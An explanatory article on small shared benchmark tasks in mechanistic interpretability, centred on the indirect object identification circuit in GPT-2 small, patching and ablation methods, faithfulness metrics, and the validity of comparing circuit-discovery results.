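# Small shared benchmark tasks in mechanistic interpretability and their validity

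## What are shared tasks and circuits?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations of its internal parts. Much of it deals with language models, which predict the next word of a text, and a large share of that work studies a few very simple behaviours. In the best known of them, a model receives the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the behaviour to a "circuit" of 26 parts of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Other groups have reused their sentences ever since, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not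 Robust*, call the IOI circuit the most studied one in the literature on language models.

A shared task is a behaviour of this kind: simple, precisely defined, with a prompt set and a score that many studies reuse.

### The transformer as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most modern language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then updates these vectors using attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the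 highest logit is the model's top prediction.

All these parts communicate through one running sum, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. It starts as the token's own vector, and each head and MLP block reads from it and adds its result back in. The stream itself does no processing, so whatever a head adds in layer 2 stays in the sum, and a block in layer 11 can read it directly unless some part in between has cancelled it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues describe such long-range links as "virtual weights". Multiplying the matrix through which an early layer writes by the matrix through which a later layer reads gives the connection between the two, however many layers lie between them.

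This is why one can draw a transformer as a graph in which every node has an edge to every later node. The nodes, also called components, are the heads and MLP blocks, and an edge is the flow of information from one node to another. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small, a number one can reconstruct. A head has three separate inputs: a query and a key, which together determine which positions it reads from, and a value, which determines what it copies. Each input can receive the original token vectors and the output of all 13 nodes in every earlier layer, which gives 31,320 edges into heads over 12 layers. The MLP blocks, which also read from the heads in their own layer, receive another 1,014 edges, and the remaining 157 go to the output.

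A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, leading from the input to the logits, that researchers claim carries out some behaviour. The nodes were originally "features", meaning properties of the input that the network encodes, but later studies used whole components instead (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) builds circuits from single neurons. Definitions also differ on how small a circuit must be. Hanna and colleagues define it as the minimal subgraph that reproduces the behaviour, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, observe that researchers typically claim only that their circuit is sufficient, without having shown that it is minimal.

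### What a task consists of

To run experiments on a task, researchers need a generator that produces prompts, a rule for making a corrupted version of each prompt, and a score. A description such as "completing the sentence with the right name" is too loose on its own.

Wang and colleagues generate IOI prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Each name is a single token, so one logit corresponds to one name. The two names can appear in either order, so a model can't succeed by always repeating the first one. Generating prompts this way takes little compute at any scale. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made 40,000 IOI prompts for *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods.

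The original prompt is called the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt is a near copy in which the information needed for the answer is removed or changed. There are several reasonable ways to corrupt the same sentence, and studies differ in which they use. Wang and colleagues replaced all the names, Hanna and colleagues replaced only the repeated name, and Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced the repeated name with the other name in the sentence.

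| Study | Corrupted prompt | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | When Alice and Tom went to the store, Bob gave a drink to | No name is clearly right |
| Hanna and colleagues | When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to | Mary and John become about equally likely |
| Zhang and Nanda | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John becomes the right answer |

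The choice of corrupted prompt matters because experiments that compare the two prompts can detect only what differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda work through several variants. If only the giver changes from John to Mary, the right answer changes from the first name in the sentence to the second, so both its identity and its position change. If the two opening names also trade places ("When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"), the answer is still John, but it now comes first, as Mary did in the clean prompt. A head that carries only the position of the answer would show up in the first comparison but not in the second. Mueller and colleagues argue that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. With a random replacement name, for example, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one.

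The usual score is the logit difference, the model's logit for the right answer minus its logit for the main wrong answer. On the clean example, that is "Mary" minus "John". A head that raises the logits of all names equally cancels out, so the score is useful for studying how the model picks between two names, but not how it knows that a name comes next. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer logits to probabilities because the contributions of a transformer's parts to the logits roughly add up. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

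### One activation patch, step by step

Activation patching replaces an internal activation (the output of some part of the model) in one run with its value from a run on another prompt. The numbers in this example are invented.

An experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and stores the output of every head. If the logits are 16 for "Mary" and 13 for "John", the difference, Mary minus John, is 3. The experimenter then runs the model on the corrupted prompt, in which Mary gives the drink. The model now prefers "John". If the logits are 13 for "Mary" and 16 for "John", the difference is −3.

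The experimenter then runs the corrupted prompt again, but replaces one head's output with the stored output from the clean run. The later layers run as usual. If this raises the logit difference from −3 to −1.5, the patch has recovered 1.5 of the 6 that separate the corrupted run from the clean one, so the head scores 1.5/6 = 0.25 on the normalised scale that Zhang and Nanda use. A score of 0 would mean that restoring the head changed nothing, and 1 that it brought back the full clean difference. Repeating this for each of the 144 heads gives a first map of where the relevant information travels.

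The swap also works in the other direction, with a corrupted output inserted into a clean run, and the two directions can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, breaking one in a clean run has no effect because the other still works, but restoring either one in a corrupted run has a visible effect. If the model needs both heads, restoring only one has no effect, but breaking either one spoils the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat restoration as a test of whether a part is sufficient, and breaking as a test of whether it is necessary.

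They also warn that a patch can raise the score just by damaging the model. Damage tends to flatten the model's predictions, which in a corrupted run lowers the logit of the wrong answer the model was favouring. In the invented example, a patch that left "Mary" and "John" with equal logits would score 0.5 without having restored anything. Looking at the two logits separately guards against this.

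### Ablation and faithfulness

Patching heads one by one yields candidates for a circuit. To test the whole circuit, researchers leave it running and ablate everything outside it, which means removing the information in those parts. Zero ablation replaces a part's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the part's average output over some set of prompts. Resampling ablation is a form of activation patching that replaces the output with the same part's output on another prompt, usually the corrupted partner.

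Zero is the crudest of these values. Later parts of the network may rely on an earlier part's average output as if it were a constant, so setting that output to zero can disrupt more than the task. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results and used means instead. Every IOI prompt repeats one name, so an average over IOI prompts would still indicate that a name is repeated, which is the kind of information the circuit is supposed to supply. They therefore averaged over the prompts with three unrelated names.

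Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, with everything outside it ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Write m for the score averaged over the prompts, C for the circuit, M for the full model and ∅ for the model with every part ablated. The basic ratio, which Mueller and colleagues use and Hanna and colleagues compute in an equivalent form, is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

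In the same invented example, the full model has a logit difference of 3. With resampling from the corrupted prompt, ablating everything is equivalent to running the corrupted prompt, so m(∅) is −3. If the circuit alone reaches 2.4, its faithfulness is 5.4/6, or 0.9. The ideal is 1, and 0 means the circuit does no better than an empty one. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that contain 1 to 2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of the model's performance.

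Some papers compute the score differently. The IOI evaluation that Miller and colleagues re-examined divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's without subtracting a baseline, which gives the same invented circuit a score of 80%. Instead of the logit difference, *MechRL* (2026) measures how far the model's whole output distribution shifts. Miller and colleagues found that even with a fixed formula, the score is highly sensitive to the ablation method.

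### Why researchers reuse the same tasks

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow common to earlier circuit studies, in which researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, decide how finely to divide the network, and then patch repeatedly until only the necessary connections remain. A clearly defined behaviour makes this easier, since a vague one is likely to involve several circuits at once, and this is a reason to choose simple tasks. Researchers use the same tasks as one another mostly for practical reasons.

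One reason to share tasks is to make methods comparable. If two groups test two methods on different behaviours with different scores, nobody can tell which method is better, and Mueller and colleagues complain that this kind of ad hoc evaluation had been common. Incompatible software makes comparison even harder. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library, describes a field in which each method has its own code repository, file format and built-in choice of ablation. A shared task removes at least one of these differences.

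Replication also takes little compute or preparation. GPT-2 small handles IOI well with only 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the prompts and their corrupted partners already exist. Constructing well-formed pairs for a new behaviour is hard, and Seth and colleagues blame this difficulty for keeping circuit discovery largely confined to the standard tasks.

Shared tasks also let researchers test a new circuit-finding algorithm on a case where the answer is already known. Conmy and colleagues used published circuits this way, checking whether their algorithm rediscovered them. In July 2026, seven of the 13 discovery algorithms that CircuitKIT offered had still been validated only on GPT-2 with IOI. Mueller and colleagues point out in a footnote that a field that keeps returning to the same tasks may improve its scores on a narrow set of prompts and little else.

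Taken literally, a high faithfulness score on a shared task means only that a particular subgraph reproduces a particular number, on prompts from one generator and under one rule of corruption. Researchers usually want to claim more, for instance that the subgraph is how the model does the task. But under the definition of faithfulness in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), two different circuits could pass the same test. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results do not extend to prompts outside the distribution they came from. Whether a circuit in one small model has a counterpart in others has to be tested separately, and Rai and colleagues point out that if it has none, each model and task will need its own laborious study. Perhaps the most important inference is about whether a method for finding circuits works. An algorithm that recovers the published IOI circuit has succeeded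 on a single circuit that people had already found by hand, but such algorithms are meant for cases where nobody knows the answer.

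## What did the indirect object task reveal about GPT-2 small?

The IOI circuit comes from a study at UC Berkeley and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In 2022 most work of this kind either explained simple behaviours in small models or described larger models in general terms. Wang and colleagues wanted to explain one natural behaviour in a real language model, all the way from the input tokens to the predicted name. Later studies reused their prompts, their tests and their names for the circuit's parts. For instance, Seth and colleagues checked six algorithms by comparing the heads each one selected with Wang and colleagues' classes of heads.

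GPT-2 small is good at the task. The team filled its 15 templates from a list of 100 English first names and a short hand-made list of places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name's average probability was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to every other token in its vocabulary. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with their own prompts in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, counting 884 errors in 100,000.

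A person could do the task in three steps: list the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and give the one that is left. The team claims that certain heads in GPT-2 small carry out roughly this procedure. To find them, the team compared each IOI prompt with a corrupted version containing three unrelated names (an "ABC" prompt), which leaves no repeated name to drop.

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching measures the total effect of a head, including whatever later heads do with its output. That makes it hard to tell a head that writes the answer from one that merely supplies information to the writer. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which isolates the influence of one head (the sender) on one later point in the network (the receiver). The receiver can be the final logits, or the query, key or value input of another head. The procedure has three steps:

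1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and on its ABC partner, and store the output of every head in both runs.
2. Run the IOI prompt again with the sender's output from the ABC run, while holding every other head at its stored IOI output. Record the input that now arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the IOI prompt a last time, giving the receiver this recorded input and letting everything after it compute as usual. The change in the logit difference measures how much the path matters.

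Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every path that passes through another head. The MLP blocks are still recomputed, so a "direct" effect here can still pass through an MLP. The team averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They worked backwards from the logits, looking at each stage for the heads that fed the ones they had just found.

### From the logits back to the repeated name

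With the logits as the receiver, only a few of the 144 heads had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference (9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero). Each head's attention weights sum to 1 across the positions it can read from, and at the last word, "to", these three heads put an average weight of 0.59 on the right name. To test whether these heads copy what they attend to, Wang and colleagues took the model's early representation of a name and passed it through each head's weights, as if the head had attended to that name alone. The same name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called these three the name mover heads.

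Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead raised the logit difference. These negative name movers also attend to the names, but they lower the logit of whatever they attend to. With the sign of their output reversed, they passed the copying test 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues guessed that such heads make the model's predictions less confident, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues later gave a more general account in *Copy Suppression* (2023).

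The team wanted to explain why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. A head attends to the positions whose keys match its query. Mary's name comes early in the sentence, before anything marks it as the answer, so the team reasoned that its key held little useful information and looked for heads that affect the queries. Using path patching, they found heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four at once, the name movers' attention shifted from Mary towards the first "John". They called these S-inhibition heads because they reduce attention to the name of the sentence's subject (S). *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) checked this connection with a different method on 100 prompts. The S-inhibition heads ranked first among the inputs to the name movers' queries but only tenth among the inputs to their keys.

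The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers in two ways, by marking a name to avoid ("John") or a position to avoid (the place where John first appears). Wang and colleagues separated these token and position signals with six sets of prompts. Replacing both names with random ones, for instance, removes the token signal but leaves the position signal intact, while exchanging the two names in the opening clause does the reverse and points the position signal at Mary. They then patched the S-inhibition outputs from each set into the original run and measured the logit difference:

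| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The numbers nearly fit a simple sum,

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

where each signal counts as 1 if it is original and −1 if it is inverted, and an unrelated token counts as 0. The mean error is 7% of the baseline. Position therefore has more than twice the weight of the name itself. When both signals point the wrong way, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

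Wang and colleagues could not say exactly what the position signal encodes. Lengthening the start of the sentence made no difference (3.57 against 3.56), which ruled out absolute position, and they expected the signal to be mostly the distance between the two Johns. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. In layer 5 they found features that respond to a repeated name according to whether its first occurrence came before or after "and". A patching test without the autoencoder supported this. Changing the names, adding filler at the start and adding more words between the two Johns still left 93% of the logit difference, as long as John stayed on the same side of "and". Changing only "and"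 to "alongside" left 43%. At least on these templates, the signal is closer to encoding which side of the conjunction the name was on than its place in the sentence.

### Where the signals come from

The S-inhibition heads attend from the final "to" to the second "John" (average weight 0.51), not the first, so any information they use about the first John must already be stored at the second. The team then looked for heads that affect the S-inhibition heads' values and found four at that position. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second John back to the first, and the team named these duplicate-token heads.

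The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the word after the first John, which in the example is "went". Elhage and colleagues had already described heads that do this, called induction heads, which continue repeated text. If a passage contains A B and then A again, an induction head at the second A attends to B and raises the logit of B. It can find B only because an earlier head has recorded at B's position that A came just before. Wang and colleagues looked for these earlier heads, called previous-token heads, by patching into the induction heads' keys at "went", and found 2.2 and 4.11. All four heads behaved the same way on repeated sequences of random tokens, which suggests that they aren't specific to IOI.

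The circuit uses the induction heads in an odd way, though, because predicting "went" after the second John would not help with the task. The S-inhibition heads apparently receive the location of the earlier John. *InversionView* (2024), which reconstructs the inputs compatible with a given activation, found that the output of head 5.5 contains the position of the name's earlier occurrence but not the name itself. Wang and colleagues had reached the same view by patching. When they patched in outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads from prompts with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Patching in outputs from prompts with a different name in John's place had less than 8% of that effect.

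The circuit includes three weaker heads that act through the keys of the S-inhibition heads. Head 0.10 resembles the duplicate-token heads, and 5.8 and 5.9 resemble the induction heads, but all three spread their attention over other tokens as well. The team called them "fuzzy" and hypothesized that they amplify the position signal.

### What happened when the name movers were gone

To check that they had missed nothing, the experimenters knocked out all three name movers together. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although the model should have lost most of its preference for Mary if those heads produced the answer.

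Path patching in the damaged model showed which heads had compensated for the loss. Heads that had barely affected the logits were now the main contributors, and the two negative heads reduced the model's preference for Mary less than before (10.7 even began to increase it). Wang and colleagues took the eight strongest heads that belonged to no other class and called them backup name movers. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to Mary and John and copy both, one favours the first John, and one attends to the second John.

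The cut-off for this class was a 2% effect on the logit difference, a threshold the paper calls arbitrary. The size of the circuit depended on such choices. A NeurIPS workshop abstract and the ICLR conference page both list 28 heads, while the paper lists 26.

Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network and so rewards spare capacity. Later work suggests this explanation is incomplete at best. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the compensation for lost name movers to the two negative heads, which have less to suppress once nothing is copying Mary. They also found weaker heads of the same type in models trained without dropout. The effect also occurs outside IOI. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) observed later parts of the network compensating for ablated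 heads on general text in several model families, although the repair was partial and varied a good deal from prompt to prompt.

More recently, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disputed whether backup heads switch on at all. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they weakened an upstream signal by degrees instead of deleting it. A true backup should stay at its resting level until the signal is nearly lost and then rise. They report that contributions instead change linearly, because the later component already opposed the signal in the intact model, and its opposition shrinks as the signal does. Of the ten IOI heads that their intervention can reach, seven fit this linear pattern, and all seven oppose the signal in this way. The other three don't fit, and most of the evidence comes from a true-or-false task in larger models, so this reading of the backup heads is plausible but not yet established.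 If it holds, "backup" is a misleading name for many of them.

### One sentence through the 26 heads

The search for the circuit worked backward from the model's output to its input. The table instead follows the direction of the model's computation, listing the circuit's heads roughly in the order they act on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
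|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | final "to" | varies |

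At "went", the previous-token heads record that "John" came just before. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and the induction heads attend to "went", where that record is stored. Both groups write to the position of the second "John", which now holds the information that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads copy this information into the residual stream, where it becomes part of the name movers' queries. These queries match John's positions poorly, so most of the attention goes to "Mary", and the name movers raise that name's logit. The negative heads partly reverse this increase, but not enough to change the answer.

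The earlier heads in this chain all deal with John, and the name movers are the first to move the word "Mary". The model identifies the indirect object by eliminating the subject, much as the three-step procedure does, but it has no separate step for listing the names.

### Is the circuit all of it, and only what is needed?

Wang and colleagues tested the finished circuit in three ways. To test faithfulness, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over ABC prompts. The logit difference fell from 3.56 in the full model to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of it under this ablation.

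A circuit can be faithful and still leave out much of what the model does. The paper illustrates this with an imaginary model that contains two identical, separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, joined by a logical OR, so the model gives the right answer if either circuit does. C₁ alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but C₂ is equally part of the model's computation. Removing the same parts from the proposed circuit and the model reveals the omission. If C₁ is the proposed circuit, removing it from both leaves the circuit empty and unable to do the task, while the model still has C₂ and answers as before.

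This comparison gives the test for completeness. Write F for the average logit difference, M for the model, C for the circuit, and C∖K for the circuit without a set of parts K. The incompleteness score is

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

and a complete circuit keeps it small for every possible K inside C. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the team searched for bad cases in three ways. Random subsets gave small scores, and so did removing one whole class of heads at a time. The third search was greedy: at each step it drew ten heads at random and added to K the one that did the most to widen the gap. This search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference (that this figure matches the one for faithfulness is a coincidence). Circuit and model can therefore agree while intact and come apart almost completely after losing a few heads. One of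 the sets consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Such mixtures have no obvious interpretation, and the team could not say from them what the circuit was missing.

Minimality asks the opposite question, whether every part is needed. Removing a single head is too crude a test when there is redundancy. In the OR model, taking a head out of C₁ changes nothing while C₂ is running, but it destroys the behaviour once C₂ is gone. A head v therefore passes if there is some set K of other heads for which

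|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. Every head in the IOI circuit reached at least 1% of the original logit difference. S-inhibition head 8.10 did so easily: with the other three S-inhibition heads removed, removing it as well lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. The backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 barely passed, with a change from 0.45 to 0.41.

This test is much more lenient than completeness, which a single bad set can refute. To keep a head, the researchers need only one favourable set, and they can choose it. The score also ignores the direction of the change. After the other two name movers are gone, removing head 9.6 raises the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, and this counts as evidence that the circuit needs the head. The figures for this test also give the intact circuit a logit difference of 2.62, which is 74% of the model's 3.56, not the 87% reported in the main text.

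The most awkward result was that a smaller circuit, which the team built for comparison, was at least as faithful as the full one. This naive circuit has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit: the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous-token heads, and two each of the induction and duplicate-token heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's. This may be partly because it omits both the negative and the backup heads, and the two omissions shift the logit difference in opposite directions. (Removing just the negative heads from the full circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07.) Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, which is the best argument for the additional 13 heads. The two circuits did about equally badly when a greedy search chose which heads to remove.

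### What the circuit left unexplained

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second John, how the induction heads' output comes to serve as a pointer, or what the layer norms (rescaling steps between the blocks) contribute. They also lacked time to check in the weights that the duplicate-token heads detect matches and copy positions. They studied one small model and took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, where *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) later reproduced the circuit. Despite these gaps, they correctly predicted from their account that repeating both names would confuse the model.

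The largest gap in the explanation is the MLP blocks. The circuit consists only of attention heads, because only attention can move information between positions, but all 12 MLP blocks stayed active in every test of it. The 87% is therefore the score of the 26 heads together with every MLP block. Knocking out the blocks one at a time suggested that only the first matters much; without it, the model prefers the wrong name. But knocking out the other 11 together also reversed the preference, to a logit difference of −1.1. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that the later blocks still contribute little individually after further training on IOI, which leaves open what they do as a group.

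The circuit also explains the model's successes far better than its mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues ran the circuit on prompts that GPT-2 small gets right, it chose the same name 99.5% of the time. On prompts that the model gets wrong, it made the same mistake only 15.2% of the time and otherwise gave the correct answer. An average over all prompts hides this difference almost entirely because the model gets fewer than one prompt in a hundred wrong.

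They then searched for heads that would reproduce the errors when added back. On 26,000 new prompts, adding 63 head-position pairs raised the share of reproduced errors from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure reproduced a median of 29% of the errors and at most 41%, so the improvement depended on which heads were added.

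Most of the recovered errors passed through heads already in the circuit. Feeding just the altered S-inhibition signal to the name movers reproduced 120 of the 137 new errors. Part of the cause was the object in the sentence, which is irrelevant in the original account. Replacing the information that the added heads took from the object word (such as "bone") with that from "snack" restored the right name in 107 cases. Patching only the name movers' keys at the position of the right name reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, although Wang and colleagues had set those keys aside as unlikely to matter.

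## Which other small language tasks are reused, and why these?

The IOI circuit covers 26 attention heads but leaves the MLP blocks unexplained. A second GPT-2 small task, Greater-Than, partly filled that gap the following year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave the model prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and looked for the parts that make it favour endings above 32.

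Because there are many right answers, a logit difference between two tokens would not do. The score compares all the valid endings with all the invalid ones:

probability difference = (sum of p(y) for y > YY) − (sum of p(y) for y ≤ YY)

YY is the last two digits of the start year, and p(y) is the probability the model gives to the two-digit ending y. GPT-2 small averages 81.7% over 10,000 prompts. A model that always answered 99 would get a perfect score, so the team also measured p(YY+1) − p(YY−1), the jump in probability at the start year. This averages 6.0%, which a constant answer could not produce.

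Hanna and colleagues made the corrupted prompt by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01, which makes nearly every ending valid. They then used path patching, as the IOI team had, to work back from the logits to a circuit of four MLP blocks (layers 8 to 11) and seven heads (layers 5 to 9). When they gave the real year only to the circuit's paths and 01 to everything else, the probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When they swapped the two inputs, it was −36.6%.

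Multiplying each part's output by the matrix that produces the logits shows what that part contributes. The heads attend to the start year and raise the logit of that same number above every other token's, which would give a wrong answer on its own. MLP blocks 9 and 10 raise the logits of larger numbers, so the comparison itself seems to happen there. Block 11 favours roughly the first 50 years after the start, and the model's probabilities drop after 15 to 20 years, so the behaviour isn't pure arithmetic. The probabilities may drop because the model has learned how long wars and pilgrimages tend to last.

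*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) describes the docstring task in a model with no MLP blocks. A docstring is the explanatory text inside a Python function. In one example, the function takes the arguments "count" and "version", the docstring has already described "count", and the model should predict "version" next. To do this, the model has to identify which argument the docstring has just described and copy the following one from the function's first line.

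In the Acronym task, GPT-2 small reads a three-word name followed by an opening bracket, then writes the initials. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco et al., 2024) traced this behavior to eight attention heads. The answer is three tokens long, which is unusual among these tasks.

The remaining two families come from work on bias and from linguistics. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a gendered-pronoun task in which the expected next word after "After the long meeting, Ronald said that" is "he". Changing Ronald to Amy makes it "she". A companion task starts from an occupation ("The photographer wished that") and has a stereotyped answer but no correct one. In subject-verb agreement tasks, the model has to produce a verb that matches its subject, sometimes with another noun between them. After "The song the ministers admire", the verb should be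 singular to match "song".

The table gives one version of each task. All but Docstring were first traced, or are shown here, in GPT-2 small.

| Task | Example prompt | Answer | Published circuit | What it adds to IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | 33 to 99 | Four MLP blocks, seven heads | A computation in the MLPs, many right answers |
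| Docstring | A function whose docstring has reached its second argument | The argument's name | Attention heads only | Code, a model without MLPs |
| Acronym | The Chief Executive Officer ( | C, E, O | Eight heads | Several tokens in a row |
| Gendered pronoun | Margaret is describing | herself | About 785 edges | An association between names and gender |
| Subject-verb agreement | The song the ministers admire | is (or another singular verb) | Five components | Grammar across an intervening noun |

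The last two circuits differ from the others because algorithms selected them and no one traced them by hand. The figure of 785 edges is an average over 20 runs in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. The five agreement components come from *Beyond Patching*, which ranks components by comparing gradients across paraphrases of a prompt. That set improved the score on all three of the paper's agreement tasks, but it improved the score on the occupation task even more. Neither circuit is much use as a reference answer for testing another algorithm.

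### Why these tasks and not others

Most of these tasks have a one-token answer because the usual scores are computed from the model's output at a single position. GPT-2's tokenizer stores a common year such as 1700 as one token, so the model would never see "17" followed by "00" in ordinary text. Hanna and colleagues therefore dropped all such years. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* took its grammar tasks from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one member is grammatical, and kept only the six types whose pairs differ just in the last token. The one-token requirement excludes explanations, translations and anything else where the model has to build on its own earlier words. The Acronym task has an answer of several letters, but each letter is a single token with one right value.

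The task must also be one that a small model can do, because patching thousands of edges is slow in a large network and a circuit can't explain a behaviour the model doesn't have. Hanna and colleagues say they chose the model first. They wanted GPT-2 small for its size, knew that even larger models struggled with mathematics, and designed a task it could do. The need for a small model rules out multi-step reasoning and most of what people use current models for. Researchers also keep using the same model because earlier methods were built for it. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports its main results on GPT-2 because no other model works with all the earlier discovery methods.

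A third constraint comes from the corrupted prompt. *Beyond Patching* specifies that, for a gradient-based method, the two prompts should differ only in the feature under study and keep the same form, length and tokenization. Otherwise the difference between the two runs also reflects incidental differences in wording. Names, years and singular or plural nouns are easy to swap in this way. No obvious one-word change removes the information needed to summarise an article, so a task like that is rarely chosen.

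Even when the change to the prompt is natural, comparing the two prompts doesn't reveal the computation they share. In Greater-Than, the clean and corrupted prompts both lead to a two-digit number, so the published circuit covers how GPT-2 selects among years but not how it predicts that a number comes next.

Researchers also like tasks for which a person can write down the steps. With steps such as "find the start year and prefer anything larger", they know what to look for and can recognise that a head attending to the year makes sense as part of the answer. Factual recall fits less well, because someone who knows that Ashgabat is the capital of Turkmenistan can't list the steps by which they know it. This is a preference more than a rule, since the 12 tasks in *Beyond Patching* include capitals and the nationalities of famous people. It also carries a risk, because the written procedure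 may be simpler than the model's. The Greater-Than rule doesn't include plausible durations, but GPT-2 small does seem to take them into account.

### One name, several tasks

Two papers that report scores on "IOI" often use different tests. The table compares the original study with *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, *Beyond Patching* and *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on speeding up circuit discovery with low-precision arithmetic.

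| Version of IOI | Prompts | Source of replacement values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study (2022) | 15 templates, errors included | Averages over prompts with three unrelated names | Logit difference |
| *All Circuits Lead to Rome* | 15 templates, only prompts the model gets right | Zeros, in most tests | Accuracy |
| *Beyond Patching* | Seven templates, plus paraphrases | A prompt with a third name as the giver | Logit difference |
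| *PAHQ* | 1,000 examples | A corrupted prompt | Logit difference, shift in the output distribution, accuracy |

Filtering out the model's mistakes barely changes an average over IOI prompts for GPT-2 small, which gets more than 99% of them right. For a weaker model, filtering could remove a large share of the prompts and make the behaviour look much more reliable than it is. Filtering also removes the prompts on which the IOI circuit's output most often differs from the model's.

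The change in scoring matters more. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* counts a prompt as correct if the right name is more probable than the wrong one, by any margin. A circuit that cut the logit difference from 3.56 to 0.1 on every prompt would therefore have 100% accuracy, but would keep less than 3% of the behaviour by the original study's measure.

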